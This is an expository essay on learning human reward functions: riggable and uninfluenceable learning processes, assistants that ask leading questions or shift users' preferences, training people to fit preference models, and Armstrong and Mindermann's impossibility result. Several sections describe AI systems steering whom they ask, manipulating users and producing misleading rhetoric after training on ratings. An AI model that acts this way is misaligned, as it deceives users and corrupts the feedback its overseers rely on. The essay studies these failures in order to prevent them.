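A partial substitute is to choose learners with opposite starting points. Suppose one assistant begins with an estimate of +5 for the hotel gap and another with −5, both with a variance of 1. After the same n readings, their estimates differ by 40/(4 + n), which is below 0.1 once there are more than 396 readings. Any assistant with the same variance and a prior estimate between these two would then reach nearly the same answer. If their estimates for the sleeper also began 10 apart, and they treated it as a separate question, those estimates would still be 10 apart, which shows that the traveller should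 be asked about the sleeper next. The comparison would not reveal the error caused by the free drink, because both assistants would converge on the same wrong number.

Developers could try something similar with reward models, since a base model's starting point is easy to change. To check their scoring method, Christian and colleagues fine-tuned a small Gemma model on 360 question-and-answer pairs that praised authority. The model then answered every test question about the greatest thing with one of ten words it had been trained to give, such as "obedience" or "tradition". They did not train a reward model from it. A developer could train one reward model from the fine-tuned Gemma and another from the original, using the same human comparisons, and measure how many comparisons it takes for the two to give similar scores.

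## When the learner influences the choices it learns from

An assistant that books holidays decides which hotels to show the traveller, when to ask her a question and how to word it, so its behaviour affects the answers it learns from. The learners that Barnett, Villin, Merker and their colleagues built learn faster because they choose their own questions. But if a learner is also trying to score well on whatever reward function it ends up with, it can gain by asking questions whose answers lead to a function that is easy to score well on.

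### Choosing which parent to ask

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a child who is unsure whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent and treats the answer as final. Success comes more easily in banking, so the child can expect a reward of 10 if the answer is "banker" and 1 if it is "doctor".

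Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". A child who wants the highest reward will ask the mother. The child learns nothing from her answer and has in effect chosen a reward function by choosing whom to ask.

In *Why we want unbiased learning processes*, Armstrong calls a learning process unbiased if the expected probability of each reward function is the same whatever the learner does. For a policy π and a reward function R, this expected probability is

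Σ P(h | π)·P(R | h)

The sum runs over every possible history h of actions and observations. P(h | π) is the chance that the policy leads to that history, and P(R | h) is the probability that the learner then gives to R. In the child's case, it is the chance of hearing "banker" or "doctor":

| What the child expects | "Banker" if the child asks the mother | "Banker" if the child asks the father | Unbiased? |
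|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Yes |
| Each parent separately is equally likely to give either answer | 50% | 50% | Yes |
| The mother leans towards banking, the father towards medicine | 80% | 30% | No |
| The mother will say "banker", the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | No |

The third row, which we added, shows that the child can have a motive for steering without being certain of the answers. Asking the mother is worth 0.8·10 + 0.2·1 = 8.2 on average, and asking the father is worth 3.7. The child follows the same rule in every row: believe whichever parent answers. Whether the process is biased depends on both this rule and how the parents would respond.

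### Learning without steering

An unbiased learner's estimates still change. In the first row, the child's probability for banking moves from 50 percent to either 100 or 0, but the average of the two is still 50. Armstrong and colleagues show that at every step of an unbiased process, whatever the learner does next, its current estimate equals the average of the estimates it might have afterwards.

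For example, suppose the assistant thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the beach hotel is worth 1 more to the traveller than the station hotel, and a 40 percent chance that it is worth 1 less. If k = 1 and the assistant asks a neutral question, it expects her to choose the beach hotel 55 percent of the time. That choice would raise the probability that the beach hotel is worth more to her from 60 to 80 percent, and choosing the station hotel would lower it to 36 percent. Weighted by the chance of each choice, the average is still 60 percent.

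Now suppose the assistant asks, "You'd rather be by the sea, wouldn't you?", and 90 percent of people say yes whichever hotel they prefer. If the assistant treats the answers as replies to the neutral question, its confidence that she prefers the beach hotel averages 76 percent after one question and reaches 99.98 percent after nine yeses and one no. An assistant that allowed for the wording would stay at 60 percent, because the answers contain no information about her tastes.

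The leading question works because the learner's behavioural model is misspecified. Bayesian updating with a correct model of how the learner's actions affect the answers is always unbiased. But a system can discover by trial and error that leading questions raise its score, even if its rule for interpreting answers ignores how the questions were worded. For example, if beach hotels nearly always have rooms and station hotels are often full, a traveller who seems to like beaches is easier to satisfy, so the system can score higher by asking questions that favour beaches.

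Legitimate information gathering can look wasteful when we judge it by one reward function at a time. *Why we want unbiased learning processes* describes such a case, to which we have added numbers. A child finds out which of two equally likely careers, banking or medicine, is right and trains for it. This is worth 1 by the correct reward function and −2 by the other. By the banking function alone, the plan is worth ½·1 − ½·2 = −0.5 on average, less than the 0 for doing nothing, and the same is true by the medical function alone. The plan is still good, because it always gains 1 by the function that turns out to be correct.

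### Actions that are worse for every reward function

A biased learner can make choices with no such justification. Suppose asking the mother carries a penalty of 1, whichever career is right, and the child again knows that she will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor".

| | Reward if banking is right | Reward if medicine is right |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 |

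Asking the father is better by 1 in both columns. But asking the mother makes banking right and asking the father makes medicine right, so the child compares 9 with 1 and asks the mother.

An unbiased learner that maximises expected reward never makes this kind of mistake. Suppose every possible result of one action is worse than every possible result of another, according to every reward function. Then each function has a threshold between the two sets of results. Because the learner is unbiased, the expected probability of each reward function is the same for both actions, so the thresholds can be averaged using these probabilities as weights. The worse action's expected reward is below this average and the better action's is above it, so the learner chooses the better action.

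Armstrong and colleagues prove this for a slightly weaker property, being unriggable, which requires only that the expected reward function, averaged over the candidates, does not depend on the policy. They also prove a converse. For any riggable process, one can replace the candidate reward functions with others so that the best policy is certain to do worse than some alternative by all of them. A riggable learner may therefore behave sensibly with one set of reward functions and absurdly with another.

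In a more disturbing example from a commenter on *Why we want unbiased learning processes*, an assistant can give a person heroin or ask first. Under either reward function it might learn, asking is worth 2 more than not asking. If it asks, the person will refuse, and it will learn a function under which asking was worth 1. If it gives the drug without asking, it will see the person's ecstasy and learn a function under which doing so was worth 5, so it doesn't ask.

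The commenter suggests that the learner should choose each action using its current estimate of the reward function and update the estimate only afterwards. This would stop the child from giving up reward to ask the mother, because with each career at 50 percent, asking her is worth 4.5 and asking the father is worth 5.5. But a reply points out that the estimate still depends on the learner's earlier actions. A learner that plans as if its estimate will never change also has no reason to give up reward for useful information.

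### When unbiased is not enough

Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that is about to play chess. A coin flip decides whether it plays white or black, and it normally gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the flip, it can choose to be rewarded instead if the other side wins. Either way, there is a 50 percent chance that its reward will depend on white winning, so the process is unbiased. But the agent switches, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

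They therefore define a stricter property. A learning process is uninfluenceable if the correct reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the learner's actions can reveal but not change. Parents who always agree meet this condition, but parents who answer independently do not, because when they would disagree, the child's choice of which parent to ask determines which career is right.

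Designers can make any learning process uninfluenceable by basing it on a counterfactual. Armstrong and colleagues imagine telling an agent to maximise the reward function that someone will write down and put in an envelope in an hour. The agent could write its own function and put that in the envelope instead. If the instruction refers to what the person would have written had nobody switched the agent on, tampering with the envelope doesn't change which function the agent is told to maximise.

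The researchers tested this idea with simulated agents in a small grid. An agent could collect money (worth 10 to a banker) or a stethoscope (worth 1 to a doctor), and it lost 0.1 for each step. The standard agent accepted the answer of the first parent it reached. The counterfactual agent used the answer the mother would give if it walked straight to her, and the researchers treated this answer as correct.

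| Parents' answers | What the standard agent did | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visited the mother, then took the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asked nobody and took the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent, either equally likely | Asked the father, who was nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first case, the standard agent wasted four steps on a question whose answer it already knew, because only hearing the answer could change its reward function. In the second, it avoided the question because, without asking, it gave banking a 50 percent chance of being right, so the money seemed to be worth 5.

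The counterfactual agent has to know or infer what the mother would have said, which is easy in a grid but hard with real people. Preventing rigging also conflicts with human oversight. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. If the traveller can correct her assistant at any time, it may gain by influencing her corrections.

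### Changing what people want

A learner can also steer people even if it infers their preferences correctly at every moment. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a system that can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He rates the first showing at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later showing at +100. His ratings sum to zero after two steps and +100 after three, so a system that maximises their sum will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

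Planning over a shorter period removes only some of these incentives, since the system is rewarded for clickbait immediately. Using only Bob's original preferences would protect him in this example, but if he had started out as a conspiracy theorist, the system would act to keep him one. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either can reward unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. The most cautious allows only behaviour that Bob would consider at least as good as doing nothing, both before and after his conversion, which here leaves only doing nothing. Forbidding all influence would also rule out tutors and therapy chatbots, which people use because they want to change.

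Training on human ratings can similarly reward persuasion. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares a language model before and after such training. The share of answers with the top rating rose by 48 percent, to more than 80 percent. On the Marketplace benchmark, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and technically true but misleading statements. The higher ratings therefore did not indicate greater honesty, although the experiment does not show that the raters' values changed.

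### Training people to fit the model

Influence can also be deliberate and open. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) try to make people's answers fit the learner's behavioural model, rather than changing the model. They used the delivery game described earlier and two models, in which people judge clips either by partial return (the rewards within the clip) or by regret (the value lost through poor decisions).

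The researchers tried three interventions. They displayed each clip's partial return or regret, trained people to calculate one of these and judge by it, or changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage judgements by partial return, the researchers asked which path had "better immediate outcomes", and to encourage judgements by regret, which path reflected "better decision-making". The table shows what percentage of answers matched the intended rule, first in the control group and then after the intervention:

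| Intervention | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the numbers | 39 to 43 | 49 → 75 | 56 → 76 |
| Training | 10 | 54 → 76 | 69 → 75 |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | 60 → 86 | 73 → 73 |
| Changing the question | 9 | 55 → 65 | 70 → 69 |

Showing people the numbers worked well, but it requires knowing the true rewards, which a real learner is trying to find out. Training people worked in the original game, but training in regret did not carry over to a new one. People found regret training in the new game more tiring, and their answers had already fitted regret fairly well. Changing the question had a statistically significant effect only for partial return. In a version of the game with random events, however, one new question moved answers significantly towards regret, although the researchers had designed it for a different rule.

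The groups were small, and the researchers excluded many people for failing comprehension or attention checks (19 of 49 in the training experiment and 33 of 60 in the wording experiment). The results therefore apply to people who understood the game.

In most of the tests, the learner also found near-optimal behaviour more often when it learned from the influenced answers. The clearest exception was training in partial return, where the answers fitted the model much better but the learned rewards often led to poor behaviour. A learner using partial return needs certain comparisons with clips that end early to detect a constant added to every step's reward, and the data lacked these comparisons. Adding 50 artificial ones improved the results. The reward function can therefore remain only partially identifiable even after misspecification is removed.

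The case for such interventions is that no question is neutral. "Which path do you prefer?" leaves people to decide whether to consider what happens after the clip, and the learner has to infer what they decided. If people follow an agreed rule, the learner doesn't have to infer this. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their interventions change only how people use their reward function to answer, not the reward function itself.

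An obvious objection is that this fits the teacher to the learner. People trained in partial return had to say which path had the "highest score so far", which is a question about arithmetic more than preference. When asked how often they agreed that the path with the higher score was better, they averaged 4.2 on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (always), compared with 6.3 for the equivalent question about regret. About three quarters of their answers followed the higher-score rule, though many of them only partly accepted it. Training people to follow a model can also hide an error in it, because their choices may no longer show the poor fit that would have revealed the error.

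The experiments cannot show whether training changes people's values, because the researchers taught everyone the game's rewards beforehand. Outside a game, people may have no settled reward function to preserve. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often construct their answers to difficult questions about values on the spot, using whatever the question brings to mind. When they removed the least consistent raters from a dataset about harmful content, the majority verdict changed for 18.6 percent of prompts. If a question's wording helps to create a preference, changing the wording may change the preference the learner is meant to measure.

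Training a teacher to follow a rule seems easiest to defend when she already knows what she wants and accepts the rule as a way of expressing it. Developers should at least disclose what they told people to do. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), who treat collecting preferences as a form of survey design, find that developers currently disclose too little for outsiders to evaluate the resulting systems properly.

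A developer could also test whether training people to follow a rule changes what they want as well as how they answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting separate sets of answers under different rules, because answers given under one rule can contain information that answers under another lack. If one group judges by regret and a similar group by partial return, and the learner uses the right model for each, the two learned reward functions should agree wherever the data are sufficient to determine them. A lasting difference would suggest that at least one group did not follow its rule, or that the training had changed what people wanted.

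## Can a learner infer the biases together with the values?

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student probably wanted to finish on time and underestimated the work. But someone who overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later could have behaved the same way.

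A learner that knows people tend to underestimate how long tasks take can choose between these explanations. The learners in earlier sections had similar help. Evans and colleagues gave theirs a list of possible biases, and Banerjee and colleagues told theirs what the drivers wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a learner without such help cannot infer both the biases and the values from a record of choices, however large, unless it makes assumptions that no observation of behaviour can supply.

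### Any values fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a planner and a reward function, which together produce a policy, meaning what the person would do in every situation. To make the learner's task as easy as possible, they assume it already knows the whole policy. Watching the person for longer would therefore add nothing, and the learner only has to work out which part of the behaviour comes from the reward function and which from the planner.

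Suppose a traveller chooses between two airlines. The budget airline charges £80, plus £60 for a suitcase. The standard airline charges £100 with a suitcase included. She flies with the budget airline whether or not she has a suitcase. A sensible observer would conclude that she wants to save money and overlooks the baggage fee. An assistant should then book the standard airline when she has a suitcase and the budget airline otherwise.

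But her choices are compatible with any other reward function too. She might love spending money, hate the budget airline or care only about legroom. Each of these fits her behaviour if it is paired with a planner that always picks the budget airline, whatever the reward function is. Watching her in a second environment can often resolve the ambiguity from potential shaping, but it does not resolve this one, because the planner can also produce her choices there whatever the reward function is.

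Armstrong and Mindermann show that playing safe achieves little for an assistant that knows nothing about a person's reward function. They use a theorem that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for agents with a corrupted reward signal. Whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest possible.

To see why, take the reward function R with the widest range between the best policy's value, b, and the worst policy's value, w. The largest possible regret is b − w. If the assistant's policy has value v, its regret under R is b − v. If we reverse the sign of every reward, the worst policy becomes the best, and the assistant's regret is v − w. These two regrets add up to

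(b − v) + (v − w) = b − w

so at least one of them is half of b − w or more. Her behaviour fits both reward functions, so the assistant cannot rule out either. For example, if each flight is worth between −1 and 1 to her, the largest possible regret is 2. An assistant that tosses a coin can lose 1 on average, and one that always books the same airline can lose 2.

A reviewer for NIPS (2018), the machine learning conference where the paper appeared, thought this part added little to the theorem by Everitt and colleagues. The reviewer considered the argument about simplicity the main contribution.

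### Why a preference for simple explanations may not help

We can get around many impossibility results of this kind by preferring simple explanations. For example, infinitely many curves pass through ten points on a graph, but if the points lie on a straight line, we reasonably choose the line. A planner that ignores what the traveller wants looks contrived, so we might expect a learner that prefers simplicity to reject it.

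Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. They then construct several explanations that fit any policy and have very short programs. For the traveller, these are:

| Explanation | Reward function | Planner | Best booking with a suitcase | Best booking without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Minus the total cost | Maximises reward but overlooks the fee | Standard | Budget |
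| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Picks the budget airline whatever the reward | Either | Either |
| Greedy | 1 for the budget airline, 0 for the standard one | Picks the highest immediate reward | Budget | Budget |
| Anti-greedy | −1 for the budget airline, 0 for the standard one | Picks the lowest immediate reward | Standard | Standard |
| Reversed | Plus the total cost | Minimises reward but overlooks the fee | Budget | Standard |

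All five explanations predict the same choices, but an assistant that maximised the reward function would act differently under each. Under the greedy explanation it would copy her, and under the anti-greedy one it would do the opposite of whatever she does.

Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy explanations degenerate. These explanations are simple because a program can build them from any other explanation in a few steps. It runs the planner on the reward function to get the policy, then adds an instruction such as "do this whatever the reward". If the shortest explanation of a real person's behaviour takes a million bits and the extra steps take 200, each degenerate explanation needs at most 1,000,200 bits.

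The reversed explanation differs from the sensible one by two changes of sign. A program that minimises the negated reward is about as short as one that maximises the reward, so simplicity gives no clear reason to prefer either.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Also counting a program's running time would not rule out the indifferent planner, which runs as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the degenerate explanations in the table but not mixtures of them, such as one in which the person is indifferent in some situations and greedy in others.

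### Is the sensible explanation really more complex?

The degenerate explanations are therefore almost as simple as the simplest possible explanation. A learner will prefer them to the sensible explanation only if the sensible one is considerably more complex. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is, but they present this as a conjecture.

The result also depends on the programming language, because someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the single symbol 0 and all the others are extremely long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that the steps for building the other explanations add at most c bits. They leave the question of how small c has to be to intuition.

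Armstrong and Mindermann's main reason for the conjecture is that human biases are intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's biases would have to include the size of this effect for every product. It would also have to settle which influences are biases, and people disagree about that. When Slovic and Tversky asked people what was rational in Allais's pair of choices, the answers differed, and some people changed their minds after hearing an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the sensible explanation contains a lot of information that is not in the policy. They add that nobody has found a simple way to get from the policy to that explanation, despite centuries of thought about human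 rationality.

These points show that the sensible explanation is complex, but so is any explanation of a person's behaviour. Its complexity counts against it only if a shorter explanation exists. Every degenerate explanation contains the policy, and the shortest way to write down the policy might be to run the sensible planner on the sensible reward function. The sensible explanation would then be the shortest, and the degenerate ones would be slightly longer because of their extra steps. Even a slight difference could be enough to favour the sensible explanation, because a common simplicity prior halves an explanation's weight for every additional bit. An explanation that is 20 bits longer starts with about a millionth of the weight.

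The argument may also prove too much, because similar reasoning applies to physics. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions. An alternative explanation could have no initial conditions and a single law that lists everything that happens. By the same construction, it would be almost as simple as the true explanation, yet few people conclude that simplicity is no guide in physics.

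Defenders of the argument can answer that physicists mostly want predictions, which are the same however one divides an explanation into laws and initial conditions. An assistant has to separate the reward function from the planner and then maximise the reward function, so the division determines what it does. Physicists also need the division to work out what would have happened from a different starting point, so the contrast is only partial.

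They can also point out that the sensible explanation lets us calculate the traveller's losses, which it implies are £40 on each trip with a suitcase and nothing on the others. The indifferent and greedy explanations imply that she never loses anything. If no short program can calculate her losses from the policy, the sensible explanation must be longer than the policy by at least the missing information. But whether such a program exists is the point in dispute. If the shortest program for her policy already runs the sensible planner, it contains nearly everything needed to calculate the losses.

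Nobody has a program that reproduces a person's behaviour, so the conjecture remains open. A NIPS reviewer at first found a similar assumption in an earlier draft strong and unjustified, but Armstrong and Mindermann's reply persuaded the reviewer. Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity would not clearly favour the sensible explanation over the reversed one. A brain also seems unlikely to have one part that stores a reward function and another that maximises it. The shortest program for a person's behaviour may have many parts, and somebody would have to decide which of them an assistant should serve and which it should correct.

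### Assumptions that make joint inference possible

People infer each other's goals and weaknesses every day, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions, and argue that people cannot have learned them from observation alone.

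Asking the traveller what she wants does not avoid the problem, because speaking is also behaviour. If she says "I wish I had noticed that fee", an indifferent planner can produce that sentence regardless of what she wants, and under the reversed explanation it is a lie. To use the sentence as evidence of her values, the learner has to assume that she is usually sincere and knows what she wants.

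A learner could also look at how a person reaches her decisions. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. If she wants his money, she estimates her chances from the cards and calls because she expects to win. If she is attracted to him and wants to flatter him by letting him win, she infers from his confidence that he has the better hand, and calls because she expects to lose. Anyone who could read the program she was following could tell the two cases apart, but only if the variable labelled as her chance of winning really represented that, and the variables in a human brain have no labels.

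Shah and colleagues tested assumptions that require only behaviour and some background knowledge. They first assumed that the teacher plans in the same way in similar environments. This stops the learner from fitting a separate planner to each environment, but it does not rule out a teacher who always minimises the negative of her true rewards. So they added one of two further assumptions.

If the learner knows the teacher's rewards in some environments, it can work out how she plans there and use the result to infer her rewards elsewhere. Ghosal and colleagues used the same idea to estimate how noisy people were, by asking them to pursue a known goal. Rawat and Rust discuss an economic version, in which researchers know that tennis players aim to win and so can infer their beliefs from how they serve.

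In a podcast interview with Shah, Daniel Filan pointed out that experimenters can sometimes create known rewards with lottery tickets. If a person maximises expected utility and prefers winning to not winning, two tickets that double her chance are worth twice as much to her as one. This gives the learner a known scale without assuming that she values money in proportion to its amount. If a person instead weights probabilities as in prospect theory, her choices between tickets will depart from this scale, and the learner can attribute the departure to her planner.

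The other assumption, that the teacher is close to optimal, works only if the learner sees her in enough different situations. If it sees only her choices between the two airlines, a thrifty traveller making those choices would lose £40 on each trip with a suitcase, while one who enjoys spending money would lose £20 on each trip without one. If she takes a suitcase on half her trips, the assumption favours the wrong explanation, that she enjoys spending. Suppose she also books hotel rooms for £90 when equally good ones cost £150. Someone who enjoys spending would lose £60 a night by doing this, so the assumption would now favour thrift.

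Assuming that the teacher is near-optimal does not rule out the greedy explanation, because under that explanation she is perfectly optimal. Shah and colleagues also restrict the possible rewards in their experiments to ones that depend only on where the teacher is, so the learner cannot explain whatever action she took by inferring a reward for the action itself.

### Experiments with learned planners

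Shah and colleagues tested both approaches in randomly generated 14-by-14 grids, in which seven squares carried positive or negative rewards. They simulated an optimal teacher and five biased ones: a naive hyperbolic discounter, a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted teacher, one that overestimated the chance that its moves would succeed, and one that underestimated it. They also simulated a noisy version of each of the six, which followed the logit formula.

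The learner received 8,000 of a teacher's policies. It modeled her planner with a value iteration network, a neural network structured like a standard planning algorithm. The network takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. The learner can adjust the network to fit known rewards, adjust the rewards to fit a given network, or adjust both together.

- With some rewards known, the learner fitted the network to 7,000 policies for which it had the true rewards. It then held the network fixed and inferred the rewards behind the other 1,000 policies.
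- With a near-optimal teacher, the learner had no true rewards. It first trained the network on 7,000 simulated policies of an optimal agent and used it to make an initial estimate of the rewards. It then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the teacher.

For comparison, the researchers trained the same network to imitate an optimal or a noisily rational agent and did not adapt it to the teacher. They scored each method by planning perfectly for the inferred rewards and measuring how much true reward this earned, as a percentage of the maximum. The table averages their results for teachers with and without noise:

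| What the learner did | Teachers without noise | Teachers with noise | All teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed an optimal teacher | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Assumed a noisily rational teacher | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Learned the planner, near-optimal teacher | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Learned the planner, some rewards known | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |

Learning the planner did better on average than assuming either standard model, but much of this advantage came from adapting to noise. A learner that knew only whether the teacher was noisy and assumed the matching standard model would have averaged 85.7 percent, almost as much as the method for near-optimal teachers. The method with known rewards did better with some of the biases themselves. For the noisy hyperbolic discounters, it earned almost 99 percent, compared with about 76 percent for a learner that assumed noisy rationality.

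The network was also only an approximate planner. When the researchers replaced it with an exact planner, the score with an optimal teacher was 98.1 percent, compared with 86.9 percent for the learned planner with known rewards and 88.5 percent for the one without them. The exact planner also beat both for every biased teacher without noise, even though it made no allowance for bias. With the naive discounter, for example, it scored 96.1 percent, compared with 91.1 and 87.5 percent. But it did badly with some noisy teachers, scoring only 8.7 percent with the one who was noisy but otherwise unbiased.

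Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning the biases was much smaller than the loss from approximate planning. They recommended combining flexible learning with knowledge of human biases. Their networks dated from 2019, and a better network could reduce the loss from approximation. Unlike many real decisions, the task also had an endpoint that made inference fairly easy. A teacher who eventually reached the best square revealed where it was, however badly she planned the route.

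### Predicting choices without learning values

Shah and colleagues also tried the most obvious approach, which is to start with an untrained network and adjust it together with the rewards until they reproduce the teacher's behaviour. They measured how well each method predicted the teacher's actions in new grids, where the rewards were the same but the walls had moved. These are the results for the optimal teacher:

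| Method | Actions predicted correctly | Reward earned |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network, adjusted together with the rewards | 72.4% | 2.6% |
| Network first trained to plan optimally, then adjusted together with the rewards | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Network trained on known rewards | 62.0% | 86.9% |
| Exact planner | 25.7% | 98.1% |

The method that predicted best earned almost nothing, while the one that predicted worst earned the most. Several actions are often equally good, which makes accurate prediction difficult even with the right rewards. The untrained network earned an average of 2.6 percent with every type of teacher.

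Its predictions were good because they depended only on the combination of the network and the rewards, and the network could learn to interpret the inferred rewards in any way that produced the right actions. A square that the teacher wanted to reach might have a negative number, as long as the network predicted moves towards negative numbers. An exact planner that maximises those numbers would then avoid the square. Shah explained in the interview with Filan that the true rewards were roughly symmetric around zero, so planning for an arbitrary reward function should earn about zero on average.

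A developer who picked between these methods by testing their predictions on new choices would therefore pick the worst one. More data of the same kind would not reveal the mistake, because the predictions are accurate. The researchers could tell the methods apart only because they had written the simulation and knew the true rewards.

Starting from an optimal planner raised the result from 2.6 to 88.5 percent, but it expresses the assumption of near-optimality imprecisely. Filan noted that the strength of the assumption depends on training details such as how long training lasts and how large each adjustment is. Training could instead apply a fixed penalty for moving away from the optimal planner, which Shah agreed would be easier to control.

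Conversely, a learner can sometimes act well without knowing a person's values. For example, an observer can do well by copying the latest choice of a teacher who is still learning, even if it cannot recover her rewards. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this also works when decisions are linked. If the observer copies her latest action in each state, its total loss exceeds hers by at most the number of states.

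### Limits on error instead of a model of the bias

Kim and colleagues express near-optimality as a number, an upper limit on how much value each teacher loses. If the limit equals the largest possible loss, every reward function remains a candidate, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. A smaller limit excludes reward functions under which the teacher would do very badly.

Even a very low limit cannot exclude a reward function that gives the same number to everything, because nobody can lose anything under such a function. This is the reward function in the indifferent explanation. Kim and colleagues therefore also assume that the teachers do better than some baseline, such as acting at random. From the remaining candidates, they choose the reward function under which the teachers outperform the baseline by the most.

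They tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 hidden shortcuts. Each teacher knew only one shortcut and otherwise took the ordinary route, so no teacher was close to optimal, but together they knew all the shortcuts. The researchers scored policies with the learned reward function and measured how far the truly best policy fell below the highest possible score. This gap shrank from 0.389 with one teacher to 0.043 with 20. With a standard maximum-entropy method, which favours common behaviour, the gap barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550, because most teachers ignored any given shortcut.

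Kim and colleagues found a similar difference when they trained a small language model on arithmetic tasks that required five tools. Each of five teachers could use one tool correctly and made errors with the others. With all five teachers, the learned function ranked a correct answer above a nearly correct one 75 percent of the time. The maximum-entropy method did worse than guessing, averaging 32 percent across different numbers of teachers.

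When nobody knows how much the teachers lose, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous limits and tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data. This could fail if performance means predicting the teachers' choices, because the untrained network in the 2019 experiments would have looked best by that measure.

Other recent work specifies the form of a bias but not its strength. *More Than Irrational* (2025) treats apparently irrational behaviour as the result of imperfect memory. Its learner chooses a model of how memory fails and infers the details from what a person does. The paper assumes that both the person and the learner know how the environment works, and it acknowledges that its memory model is probably too simple for sophisticated agents. The approach is close to the middle ground that Shah and colleagues recommended, and it has the usual weakness that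 people may have a bias nobody thought to include.

### Behaviour in situations nobody has observed

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner knows what a person would do in every situation. A real learner has seen the person act in only some situations and has to predict the rest. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show how uncertain such predictions can be even for an agent without biases. They study AI systems that maximise expected utility and correctly predict the effects of their actions in the environment where the observer watches them. At first, they also assume that the observer can see the utility of each outcome.

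In one example, a medical system chooses between two treatments, A and B. Forty percent of patients have a certain blood pressure, and among them A works for half and B works for all. Suppose every patient then takes a second drug that produces this blood pressure. The system will not necessarily choose B, because unobserved factors, such as a patient's fitness, may affect both blood pressure and recovery. The drug may therefore not make other patients respond like those who had this blood pressure naturally.

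Bellot and colleagues construct two possible sets of beliefs for the system that both fit all the observations perfectly. Under one, A would work for 20 percent of patients taking the drug and B for 80 percent, so the system would choose B. Under the other, A would work for 80 percent and B for 40 percent, so it would choose A. Across all beliefs that fit the observations, B's expected success rate could be anywhere from 40 percentage points lower than A's to 80 points higher. The observer therefore cannot predict which treatment the system will choose, even knowing the system's goal exactly and knowing that the system plans perfectly.

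Observing more environments or knowing what causes what can narrow this range. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the environment changes in an unspecified way, the observer cannot rule out any decision.

The uncertainty grows when the observer does not know the system's values. Suppose the system has its own idea of health, and by that standard at least 90 percent of the patients who test healthy are healthy. The difference between the treatments, by the system's standard, could then be anywhere from 64 points in favour of A to 82 points in favour of B. If the observer knows nothing about how the system's idea of health relates to the test, the range extends to 100 points in either direction, and the record of past treatments does not help predict which one the system will prefer.

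## When is a departure from expected utility a mistake, and when is it a value?

A learner that corrects for bias needs a standard of unbiased choice. The corrections that Bleichrodt and colleagues proposed for standard gambles use expected utility as that standard, so they treat giving extra weight to certainty as a distortion. But a person may have good reasons to want certainty, and the correction then removes something she values.

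### The Allais choices

The best-known test is the pair of choices that Maurice Allais devised. Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, gives this version:

- In the first choice, you can have $1 million for certain, or a gamble with an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing.
- In the second choice, you can have an 11 percent chance of $1 million or a 10 percent chance of $5 million.

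Most people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second. No utility function fits both. Set the utility of nothing at 0, and let u₁ and u₅ be the utilities of $1 million and $5 million. Taking the certain million means that

u₁ > 0.89·u₁ + 0.10·u₅, and therefore 0.11·u₁ > 0.10·u₅

Taking the chance of $5 million in the second choice means that

0.10·u₅ > 0.11·u₁

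which is the opposite.

A learner that assumes noisily rational choice will still return a utility function. If a woman always chooses as most people do, the best fit makes u₅ exactly 1.1 times u₁, which would make her indifferent between the options in both choices. The model then predicts that she will make this pair of choices only a quarter of the time. After enough repetitions, the learner can detect that its model is wrong, but not which of her choices it should correct, if either.

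Leonard Savage, who built his own version of expected utility theory, at first chose as most people do. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe how he changed his mind. He imagined that a draw from 100 numbered tickets decided every prize. With Buchak's prizes, which are twice as large as Savage's, the tickets pay these amounts in millions of dollars:

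| Tickets | Certain million | Gamble | 11% chance of $1 million | 10% chance of $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
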